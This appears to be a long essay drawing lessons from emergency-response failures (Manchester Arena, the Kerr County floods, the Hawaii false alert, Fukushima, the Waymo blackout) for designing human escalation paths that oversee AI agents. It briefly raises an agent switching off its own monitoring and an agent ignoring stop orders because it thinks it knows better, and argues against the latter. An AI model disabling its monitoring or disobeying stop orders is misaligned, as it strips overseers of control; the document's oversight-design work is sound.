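On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer at Manchester Arena, at the end of a concert. The first police commander was the Force Duty Officer, Inspector Dale Sexton. After mistaken reports of gunshots, he declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to an armed terrorist who is moving around and attacking people.

The police plan required Sexton to tell the other emergency services about the declaration, but he didn't. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, the inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, thought the declaration itself was correct. But he found that Sexton had too many tasks, and that this affected who received information, what resources were available and what other commanders decided.

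The other services could not easily bypass him. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists the lack of a shared radio channel for the control rooms among the main failures. The Independent reported that only one paramedic was in the City Room for the first 40 minutes and that the first fire engine took more than two hours to arrive. According to ASIS International, Saunders said that if the services had assessed the risk together, more paramedics should have gone in.

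Information also had trouble getting in from the scene. Andrea Bradbury, a counter-terrorism officer who had retired two months earlier, was waiting for her daughter when the bomb exploded. She recognised it as a bomb and didn't think anyone was shooting. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) describes how she phoned an on-call counter-terrorism officer in neighbouring Lancashire three times because she wanted senior officers to know there had been a single explosion. Anyone deciding whether Operation Plato still made sense needed this information, but she had to find her own way to get it to them. Later, with injured legs, she went to the Manchester force's headquarters to tell them in person.

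By 2017, Greater Manchester Police was well aware that a major attack could overwhelm its Force Duty Officer, according to the inquiry findings in Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. The force admitted that it hadn't acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the officer's burden.

Police Professional's *Counter terror head ‘determined’ inquiry findings help shape response to terrorism* reports that Saunders recommended the force regularly review its plans with people who have done the Force Duty Officer's job. A company could review its escalation path in the same way with the engineers who answer the agents, since they know which duties they would neglect first under pressure. Passing on information to other teams is likely to be one of those duties, because the other teams won't complain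 about missing a message they weren't expecting.

### An approval that took one minute

On 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed at least 117 people in Kerr County, Texas. At 4:22 a.m., Lee Pool, chief of the volunteer fire department in Hunt, asked the sheriff's dispatcher to send a CodeRED alert, which goes to the phones of people who have signed up. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it, according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials’ messages show lack of information* (2025).

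Early news coverage, including a report by Good Morning America (2025), quoted this exchange and described a much longer delay than officials later confirmed. The sheriff's testimony to state lawmakers four weeks after the flood doesn't support the natural conclusion from that coverage, that the request had been waiting for the supervisor. The table combines his timeline, as reported by Ligon in *Kerr County officials give timeline of emergency response to flooding*, with call records from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

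| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning, which goes directly to phones |
| 3:38 | The weather service starts calling the sheriff's office and the county's emergency coordinator |
| 4:03 | Having reached neither, it upgrades the warning to a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 | Pool asks for a CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it |
| 4:32 | The weather service reaches the sheriff's office |
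| 5:01 | The CodeRED alert goes out |
| 5:10 | The river peaks at Hunt, at 37.5 feet |
| 6:19 | The weather service reaches the coordinator |

The approval took one minute, and sending the alert took another 38. The sheriff, Larry Leitha, said the dispatchers were overwhelmed, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025). Two people were on duty, and between the request and the alert, dispatch handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio messages, nearly five a minute in total.

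Abolishing the approval would therefore have saved only a minute. Letting the sergeant send the alert while approving it would have helped much more. A company can miss the same kind of delay if it measures only how long its engineer takes to approve a request. If the engineer approves an agent's request to disable a leaked password, but another busy person has to disable it, the password stays usable even though the dashboard shows a quick decision.

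The weather service's calls got stuck at the same desk. The Kerr County Lead's *State emergency chief details Kerr County failures* reports that dispatch received 87 calls from the Hunt area in a single hour and that the weather service's calls were cut off immediately. The forecasters were calling to find out what was happening upstream of Hunt, where the river's south fork had no gauges. When nobody answered, they relied on radar and rain gauges and upgraded the warning 25 minutes after their first call. Going ahead without an answer was sensible, since waiting to reach the sheriff's office would have delayed the upgrade by another 29 minutes.

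In the county's own escalation path, nobody was covering for the officials who were unavailable. The Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* (2025) reports that the emergency coordinator was home sick and the county judge, who headed emergency management, was asleep at a lake house outside the county. A deputy woke the sheriff at 4:20 a.m., but the sheriff didn't immediately try to reach the judge. The fire marshal was formally next in line for the coordinator's job, but the coordinator had no delegate on watch. The state official who had tried to contact the coordinator the day before didn't know he was off duty.

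A list of substitutes is therefore not enough. Google's rule that a handover counts only when the new commander accepts it would have exposed the gap on the afternoon of 3 July. A company could likewise set its software to mark an engineer as away only after a named colleague has agreed to take the agents' escalations.

When Kerr County flooded again in July 2026, the sheriff's office handled 234 flood-related calls, and Leitha said none went unanswered (KPRC, 2026). That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that warnings went out in time.

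### A warning that reached the top and stopped there

Some of the victims were at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp about five miles upstream of Hunt. The camp's counselors, many of them teenagers, had no phones or radios in the cabins. At about 2:30 a.m., two of them left the cabins closest to the river and ran through the storm to the office to report that water was coming in.

They reached the person in charge, Dick Eastland, within minutes. He and his son Edward drove back with them, decided that the water was running off a hill and not rising from the river, and told them to use towels. At about 2:55 the gate guard radioed that water was coming through her house. Eastland then decided to evacuate.

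The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concluded that all the campers could still have walked to safety at that point. Instead, three men began moving them by car, a few cabins at a time. They never used the loudspeakers, and nobody asked the dozens of other adults nearby to help. Twenty-five campers, two counselors and Eastland died.

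Faster escalation would have made little difference to the first warning, because the counselors had already reached the top. Eastland had an innocent explanation for the water, and nobody was there to question it. The investigators found that if he had a level of flooding in mind at which the girls should leave, he hadn't told the staff. An engineer can make a similar mistake when an agent reports strange deletions and a scheduled clean-up seems to explain them. A good escalation path therefore lets people and agents report again when new facts arrive, without treating the second report as a duplicate.

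The camp's written instructions also told campers and counselors to stay in their cabins unless the office said otherwise, so the default when no word came was to wait. Some counselors ignored the rule and led their campers out. In the cabins where most of the victims had been sleeping, counselors and campers were still waiting for instructions when the water became too deep to walk through. Waiting is a good default for an agent asking to delete a table, but it is dangerous when the harm grows in the meantime.

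Texas now requires camps to have an approved emergency plan, a radio for weather alerts and a public-address system that works without the internet. These requirements mostly improve communication from the top down. Lawmakers said they hadn't known when they wrote the laws that the counselors had no way of reaching the camp's owners, and that this was the only deficiency in the report they hadn't addressed, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

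### A false alarm that took 38 minutes to correct

Hawaii's emergency agency had the opposite problem on 13 January 2018. At 8:07 a.m. a warning officer mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile alert to phones and televisions across the state. The agency didn't require a second officer to confirm such an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, which describes the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) findings.

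The people in charge learned almost at once that the warning was false. The US Pacific Command, which is responsible for telling the state about real missiles, quickly verified that there wasn't one, and the agency told the governor, David Ige, at 8:09. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Ige shared it at 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password, MPR News (2018) reported. The correction didn't go out through the alert system that had carried the false warning until 8:45.

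The alert had too few checks, and there was no prepared way to correct it. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. It recommended that agencies have a second trained person check each alert, and that they decide beforehand how to correct a false one. A second check might take a minute, which is a lot when a missile could arrive in less than 20, but the false alert left people in Hawaii fearing they were about to die for 38 minutes.

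If an agent can warn a whole company that its customer data has leaked, the first person to receive the warning should have a cancellation message ready to send by the same route. Otherwise, if the warning is false, people will keep acting on it until someone finds out how to withdraw it.

### Orders from people who are too far away

When information is slow to reach people at the top, they may start managing the work themselves. After the tsunami of March 2011, Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, and his advisers couldn't get timely information about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the regulator or TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. Kan flew there on the morning of 12 March, and his office began contacting the plant directly.

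That evening the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, started pumping seawater into the first reactor to cool it. In Tokyo, Kan's advisers were still discussing whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. A senior TEPCO executive in the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the government hadn't decided, and TEPCO's head office agreed. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore his next order, told them over the video link to stop, and kept pumping.

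An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the prime minister's office had disrupted the chain of command and taken up the time of people at the plant. The commission wanted the operator to be responsible for the reactors and the government for protecting the public outside. This division is sensible, but it will last only if the government trusts the information it gets. Likewise, an engineer who has heard nothing from the agents for a day will probably open their sessions and give them instructions, even if an AI supervisor is already directing them.

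Yoshida's disobedience turned out well, but companies shouldn't train agents to imitate it. When an agent ignores an order to stop because it thinks it knows better, observers can't tell from its behavior whether it is right. It is safer to require anyone who overrules the agent's supervisor to see the supervisor's reasons first.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, people disagreed more about who was in charge than about what to do. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. One pipe showed high pressure and another showed none, and they should have concluded from this that the test had failed. A crew member offered an explanation, and the two supervisors from BP, which owned the well, accepted it.

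One of the supervisors mentioned the readings to a BP engineer on shore that evening. The engineer said they didn't fit together, but the supervisor replied that the test had succeeded, and the conversation ended there. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that BP had no policy requiring the crew to ask someone on shore about confusing results. The readings reached an expert only as a passing remark, so neither man treated the test result as still undecided.

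One manager was in charge of the rig while it was connected to the well, but the captain was in charge in an emergency. According to the US Coast Guard's investigation, nobody clearly transferred command after the explosion, and the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well. The disconnection system then failed, probably because the explosion had damaged it, so a quicker decision might not have saved the rig. The investigators still recommended rules that would settle who is in charge in normal operation and in an emergency. If a company gives one engineer authority over agents on ordinary days and another during incidents, it also has to decide who can declare an incident.

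### The Pentagon in 2001

The response to the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 went much better. Firefighters from Arlington County, Virginia, arrived within minutes of the crash, and assistant fire chief James Schwartz took command about ten minutes after it. His boss, the fire chief, left him in charge and dealt with outside support, so Schwartz, unlike Sexton later in Manchester, didn't have to do both jobs.

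An FBI agent working next to Schwartz heard that another hijacked aircraft might be on its way and told him directly, so Schwartz ordered everyone away from the building. The report turned out to be wrong, and crews returned to the fire once the alarm had passed. In Manchester, nobody had the job of passing information directly between the police and the other services.

Arlington County's report on the response credited ICS, which the fire department already used routinely, along with training and long-standing relationships with neighbouring departments and federal agencies. Good equipment can't explain the result, because phone lines were jammed, radio channels were overloaded, and messengers on foot were at times the most reliable way to communicate.

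This was one response at one site, and the county was reporting on itself. The failures are an even more selective sample, because no public inquiry follows when an overloaded duty officer remembers to call the ambulance service or a supervisor rightly stops a false alert. The inquiries are good evidence of how escalation paths break, but they can't show how often the paths break or whether organisations with more tiers lose more warnings.

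### Staff who wanted to call the police

In a similar case, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Canada, in June 2025. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and some recommended contacting the police, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

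Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it had considered a referral in 2025 but the account hadn't met its threshold. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm that criticises OpenAI's handling of the case, gives that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also reports OpenAI's argument that referring people too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

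The software and the reviewers had passed the case up to the leaders, who closed it by applying a strict rule. The leaders didn't know what would happen next, as everyone judging their decision now does. Suppose a looser rule would refer 1,000 accounts a year to the police, one of which belongs to someone planning an attack. The police, who also have a queue, would have to investigate the 999 others. That may well be worth it when lives are at stake, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell. Nobody can know whether a referral eight months earlier would have prevented the shooting, either.

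In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) described a more flexible rule. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a possible risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new rule.

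OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months ago", according to the letter, so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting, yet the old case stayed closed. Whenever a company loosens its escalation rule, it should apply the new rule to the serious cases it closed under the old one. It should also record which reviewers disagreed, because cases in which several people wanted to go further are the obvious ones to reopen first.

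### Three tiers and 2,000 escalations

Suppose a company's agents produce 2,000 escalations a day. At three minutes each, one person would need 100 hours to read them. So the company sets up three tiers below the accountable decision-maker, and each tier settles 80% of what it receives. But each tier wrongly closes 5% of the serious cases that should reach the top. The table is based on people spending four hours a day on escalations.

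| | Escalations received | People needed | Serious cases passed on, out of every 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | 2,000 | 25 | 95 |
| Second tier | 400 | 5 | 90 |
| Third tier | 80 | 1 | 86 |
| Top | 16 | 1 | |

The person at the top has only 48 minutes of work, but 14% of the serious cases never arrive. With k tiers that each wrongly close a share e, the total loss is

1 − (1 − e)^k,

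which is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% here. If two of the 2,000 escalations each day are serious, the company loses about two serious cases a week. The person at the top can't notice this, because their queue is short and every case in it looks worth their time.

The formula assumes that the tiers make unrelated mistakes. The two-person rule works best when mistakes are unrelated, but in a chain unrelated mistakes add up, because one mistake at any tier loses the case. If all three tiers would close the same 5% of serious cases, the total loss is only 5%, because the first tier closes every case the others would have got wrong.

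But 5% per tier may be too optimistic for the upper tiers if they read only a summary. If the first tier describes the counselors' report as "rainwater in two cabins", the second tier has little reason to question it. Each tier should therefore pass on the original message with its comments.

Removing a tier helps less than it seems to. Each of the two remaining tiers has to settle 91% of the cases it receives, instead of 80%, to reduce 2,000 escalations to 16. If the extra pressure to close cases raises each tier's error rate from 5% to about 7.4%, the company loses as many serious cases as before. If each tier still settles 80%, the loss falls to just under 10% of serious cases, but the person at the top gets 80 cases a day, which take four hours to handle.

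Even so, the tiers are much better than sending everything to one person. Someone with four hours a day could read 80 of the 2,000 escalations, so reading them in order would leave 96% of the serious cases unread.

### A direct line for named emergencies

A *direct channel* lets an agent, a monitor or a person send certain warnings past all the tiers to someone who can act immediately. The company writes a short list of emergencies that qualify, such as a password in a public file, customer data leaving the company, live records disappearing, or an agent switching off its own monitoring. The warning also goes through the tiers as usual.

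Suppose 70% of the serious cases are on the list and the sender recognises them. The person at the other end of the direct channel wrongly dismisses 5% of these. A serious case is then lost only if the tiers close it and the direct channel fails as well, which happens to

14.3% × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 4.8%

of the serious cases, if the mistakes are unrelated. The direct channel therefore prevents about two-thirds of the losses. It is also quicker, because a warning doesn't have to wait its turn at each tier.

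The price is false emergencies, which depend heavily on how agents use the channel.

| Routine escalations sent directly by mistake | Cases at the top each day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 48 minutes |
| 1% | 36 | 1.8 hours |
| 5% | 116 | 5.8 hours |
| 10% | 216 | 10.8 hours |

The table leaves out real emergencies, which add only one or two cases a day. An agent that uses the emergency channel whenever it is worried will soon overload the person at the top, which the tiers were supposed to prevent. The list of emergencies should therefore name events that software can check, such as a password appearing in a public file, and general worries should go through the ordinary path.

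The weather service's phone alerts already work this way, going to every phone in the area without permission from state or local officials. The 1:14 a.m. alert reached several people at Camp Mystic almost two hours before the evacuation began, but the camp had no procedure for responding to it. Each emergency on a company's list needs a first step the recipient can take at once, such as disabling the password or pausing the agents that use the affected database.

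The channel also shouldn't depend on anything the emergency will overload. The weather service was trying to reach a sheriff's office already overwhelmed by rescue calls. If the agents' emergency warnings arrive in the same inbox as their ordinary questions, the engineer may not see an emergency warning until an hour later. A separate pager or phone number is better, and the warning should go to the next named person if nobody acknowledges it within, say, five minutes. If the second person doesn't answer either, the software should take the reversible first step by itself.

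Hawaii's false missile alert suggests that it would be unwise to let a single message trigger anything drastic. Pausing ten agents for 15 minutes does little harm if the warning is false, so one agent's report can be enough for that. Shutting down the company's website or writing to every customer should still require a second person, even in an emergency.

A direct channel may also make reviewers in the tiers careless. When a legislator asked Nim Kidd, the head of Texas's emergency management agency, whether the state should be able to take over a failing local response, Kidd advised against it because local officials might stop preparing if they expected the state to step in. First-tier reviewers who know that emergencies go elsewhere could likewise stop looking for them, and the 30% of serious cases in the example that aren't on the list depend entirely on the tiers.

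The company can check for this by planting test cases in both routes. A fake leaked password should set off the direct channel. Ideally, this test runs when the first person on the list is asleep, so that it includes their substitute. A dangerous request that fits none of the named emergencies should go in at the first tier, to see how far up it gets.

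## What happens when many agents ask for help at once?

A fake password tests only whether one warning gets through. An escalation path that passes can still fail when hundreds of agents need help within the same hour, as Waymo's robotaxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer.

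Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for help rose far above the usual number, answers came more slowly, and some cars waited at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking cars or calling them back to their depots.

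Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes cars held up by traffic, so some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary of a March hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

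*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

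These records suggest the trouble started earlier and lasted longer than Waymo's timeline implies. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The city admitted it couldn't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but it also thought its busy staff had left many incidents unrecorded.

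### A cautious rule in a larger fleet

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmation checks out of caution early in its operations, and they worked well in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, which shows they could usually handle them. The checks may still have been needed, since the cars presumably asked about the harder intersections.

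The number of cars that need help is roughly the fleet size times the share of the city without power. If a company has 100 cars and an outage covers 1% of the city, about one car needs help. Waymo has roughly 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If a third of the city lost power, about 333 of them would need help. That fleet is ten times as large but would need more than 300 times as much help, so a company that hired assistants in proportion to its fleet would have far too few.

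The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so assistants might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. But the cars' rule for asking for help also mattered, and Waymo changed both that rule and how it manages outages.

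An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information, so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars encountering dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, remained unconvinced and told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

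### Robotaxi surges since the blackout

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The fault left many passengers needing help at once, although the cars themselves did not send a flood of questions. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that one man was stuck on a ring road for nearly two hours while his calls to the number on the car's screen were repeatedly cut off.

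Waymo had another jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in crowds leaving a fireworks show. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that a car can't get help without communications, and that even with them, a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once. The blackout fixes wouldn't have helped much, because a crowd caused this jam, not dark traffic lights. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the firefighters' union described lines of robotaxis that get stuck because the first car can't work out what to do.

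By November, Waymo was reducing its fleet before trouble arrived. It did this before a storm on 18 November, but one car still blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another broke down, so the company paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that on 23 November, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 a.m.

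### Why staffing for the average fails

Robotaxi companies don't publish how often their cars ask for help, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars that each normally ask for help once an hour, and 70 assistants who each need two minutes per request. The assistants can handle 2,100 requests an hour, about twice as many as they receive.

If the vehicles ask for unrelated reasons, the total varies only by chance and stays between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of hours. A manager could look at months of this data and reasonably conclude that the company has more assistants than it needs. A larger fleet's total is steadier relative to its size, which makes this conclusion look more convincing.

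Then a blackout makes every vehicle ask for help once every ten minutes, so the company receives 6,000 requests an hour. After one hour, 3,900 are waiting, which is nearly two hours of work even if no more arrive. But if this happens for one hour a month, the monthly average rises only from 1,000 requests an hour to about 1,007. The company can't predict the backlog from that average, or from the basic queue formula, which assumes a steady average rate.

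The backlog stops growing sooner if each vehicle waits for its answer before asking again, as Waymo's do at a dark traffic light. The assistants answer 35 requests a minute, which is as many as 350 moving vehicles send. The fleet therefore settles with 350 vehicles moving and 650 stopped, and each stop lasts almost 19 minutes. The queue stays below 3,900 only because most of the fleet has stopped.

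Requests from coding agents can share a cause too. If 80 of the engineer's 100 agents lose access to the sales database at midnight because a shared password has expired, they could all ask for a new one within minutes. Answering all 80 at three minutes each would take four hours.

### One answer for many requests

The engineer could settle all 80 requests in three minutes by renewing the password once, but software first has to detect that the requests share a cause. It can count how many agents report the same error or ask about the same service, and open a single case when the number jumps. One request about a dark traffic light gives little reason to suspect a blackout, but 300 from the same part of town make the cause fairly obvious.

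Settling many requests with one answer removes more work for the effort than any other remedy. In the robotaxi example, if one answer could settle 90% of the 6,000 hourly requests, the remaining 600 would keep only 20 of the 70 assistants busy.

A wrong shared answer affects every agent that receives it. If assistants get 1% of their decisions wrong, answering 5,400 requests separately produces about 54 mistakes. One shared answer has a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing 5,400. The average is the same, but a town can cope with 54 cars making wrong moves much more easily than with thousands. The company should therefore try a shared answer on a few agents before sending it to the rest. It should also set the answer to expire, so that cars don't keep treating all the traffic lights in a district as out after the power returns.

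Software can also group requests by mistake because they look alike. Suppose 79 of the agents need to read the sales database again and the last one requests permission to change it. If the software groups all of these requests, the engineer could grant that permission by accident. The software should group only requests for the same action on the same system and show the rest separately.

### Which request to answer first

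Some requests will need their own answers, and taking them in order of arrival can cause serious harm. With the backlog at 3,900, a car that starts blocking an ambulance at the end of the hour would wait nearly two hours for help. If 2% of the 6,000 hourly requests are that urgent, four of the 70 assistants could handle all of them as they arrive.

If no new requests arrive and the cost of delaying each one grows steadily, the rule from scheduling theory is to divide each request's cost per hour of delay by the time it takes to answer, and to start with the highest result. The engineer's queue might look like this, with invented costs.

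| Escalation | Cost of an hour's delay | Time to answer | Cost per minute of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in a public file | $500 | 5 minutes | $100 |
| Question that is blocking 12 agents | $120 | 3 minutes | $40 |
| Time zone for one sales report | $10 | 1 minute | $10 |

The question blocking 12 agents ranks above the time zone question partly because answering it frees all of them, much as moving the first robotaxi in a line frees the ones behind it. The rule works less well when the harm from waiting jumps at a deadline. A notice that an agent will archive a table in four minutes may have to come before the password, unless the software can extend the notice period.

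Ranking makes the lowest-ranked requests wait longer, and in a long surge people may never reach them. Ranking also takes time. If people spent 15 seconds sorting each of the 6,000 requests, they would need 25 hours of work for every hour of the blackout, so software has to do most of the sorting, using facts such as whether the car is in a traffic lane. An agent's claim that its own request is urgent is weaker evidence, because every agent benefits from a quick answer.

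Waymo said at the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA's summary. The summary doesn't describe how the system ranks them.

### A safe place to wait

During the blackout, Waymo's cars waited by default when they got no answer. Waiting is usually cautious, but a car that waits in an intersection blocks traffic. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith has pushed for years for a minimum standard for that state. In his view, a car arguably shouldn't count as fully self-driving if it pauses in a lane where a human driver wouldn't.

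A better default depends on whether the agent can safely stop where it is. A car could wait at an empty kerb, but if it is in an intersection, it could clear it before stopping. A coding agent that hasn't started moving customer records can wait for days, but one that stops after moving half of them may leave both databases unusable. It should finish or undo the move, whichever the company has tested.

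Asking earlier makes the problem easier to avoid. If the car sent its question a block before the dark light, it would have time to get an answer or find somewhere to park. The agent could likewise get approval for the whole move before moving the first record. But some early questions turn out to be unnecessary, since the light may be working again when the car arrives, and they lengthen the queue during a surge.

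Safe places can also run out. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the July fireworks and blocked it for hours. So a default that is harmless for one agent needs testing with a hundred. If 80 coding agents lose contact with a payment service and all retry after exactly ten minutes, they may overload it just as it recovers. The company can spread their attempts randomly over half an hour, though some agents will then wait longer.

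### Slowing agents as the queue grows

When fog reduces the number of planes an airport can land, air traffic controllers hold flights headed there at their departure airports. The passengers still arrive late, but the planes don't burn fuel circling. A company can do the same with agents by starting fewer jobs when the people who answer the agents' requests fall behind.

In the hypothetical blackout, 70 assistants can support only 350 vehicles if each vehicle asks for help every ten minutes. If the company does nothing, 350 vehicles keep moving and the other 650 get stuck wherever they happened to need help. If it parks 650 in advance, 350 still keep moving and the rest are out of the way. The company loses almost nothing by parking them, because they would have stopped anyway. It should probably park about 700, so that the assistants have some time for requests that arrive in clusters.

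The pause has to come early. The table shows the backlog the assistants would still have to clear if vehicles kept sending requests at the full rate and then all stopped.

| New requests stop after | Requests waiting | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 325 | 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 975 | 28 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 3,575 | 1 hour 42 minutes |

Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. The requests can't have stopped immediately, since cars heading for a depot may still reach dark traffic lights on the way. This probably helps explain why the city's reports peaked after the suspension.

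The trigger should be automatic, because a manager who has to notice the problem, discuss it and call someone will rarely act within five minutes. Software can estimate the wait by dividing the number of open requests by the number people answer per minute, and stop new jobs when the wait passes a limit. With a five-minute limit, the company would stop new rides at 175 open requests, which the hypothetical surge reaches in under three minutes.

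Such a trigger will sometimes pause agents for a surge that would have passed by itself. This does little harm with coding agents, and the company can start by pausing work that nobody needs today. It does more harm with a taxi service, because people may need rides most when the weather is bad. Waymo's pause on 23 November had no fixed end, according to Barmann. Parked vehicles should return in small groups, because if all 650 set off together while the lights are still out, they will recreate the queue within minutes.

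### Reserve staff

More assistants would let the company keep more vehicles moving. It would need 200 people to keep up with 6,000 requests an hour, so 130 would have to be on standby for perhaps one hour of need a month. People on call at home cost less but take time to start. If they begin after half an hour, 1,950 requests will already be waiting. With 200 people working, the queue would only stop growing, and even 250 would need another 78 minutes to clear it.

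Jain told the March hearing that Waymo has "dynamic systems" to increase the supply of assistants. But the company wouldn't say when it would have more capacity or how many people it had added for surges, so outsiders can't judge whether the reserve is large enough. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described the industry's choice as improving the technology or employing more remote staff for emergencies.

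Extra people don't help if the emergency also cuts them off. On the afternoon of the blackout, Waymo's facilities lost power, so at about 3 p.m. it began returning some cars to the depot. On 4 July, any cars without a mobile connection couldn't have reached an assistant even if there had been a thousand instead of 70. A company should keep some of its reserve staff in another city, on a different network, and practise calling them in. In its filing, San Francisco asks the state to require emergency plans that grow with each robotaxi fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city.

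For the engineer with 100 agents, the reserve might be two colleagues who know the systems and have agreed to help. They will be most useful for requests that have separate causes. If all three people answer the same 80 password requests, they may get in each other's way.

### A separate line for emergency callers

The dispatcher who waited 53 minutes was calling a dedicated hotline. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers to the hotline. A separate phone number doesn't prevent delays if the same event overwhelms the people who answer it.

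The city's calls were a tiny load by comparison. The 31 calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes over about five hours, an average of half a call at a time, and most of the call time was spent on hold. Other callers may have used the hotline too, but a few people with no other duties could probably have answered the city's calls promptly, though they would have little to do on most days.

On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, the city's dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The mayor had to contact the company directly during the blackout as well. This escalation path is very unreliable because it depends on a politician having the right contact and being available.

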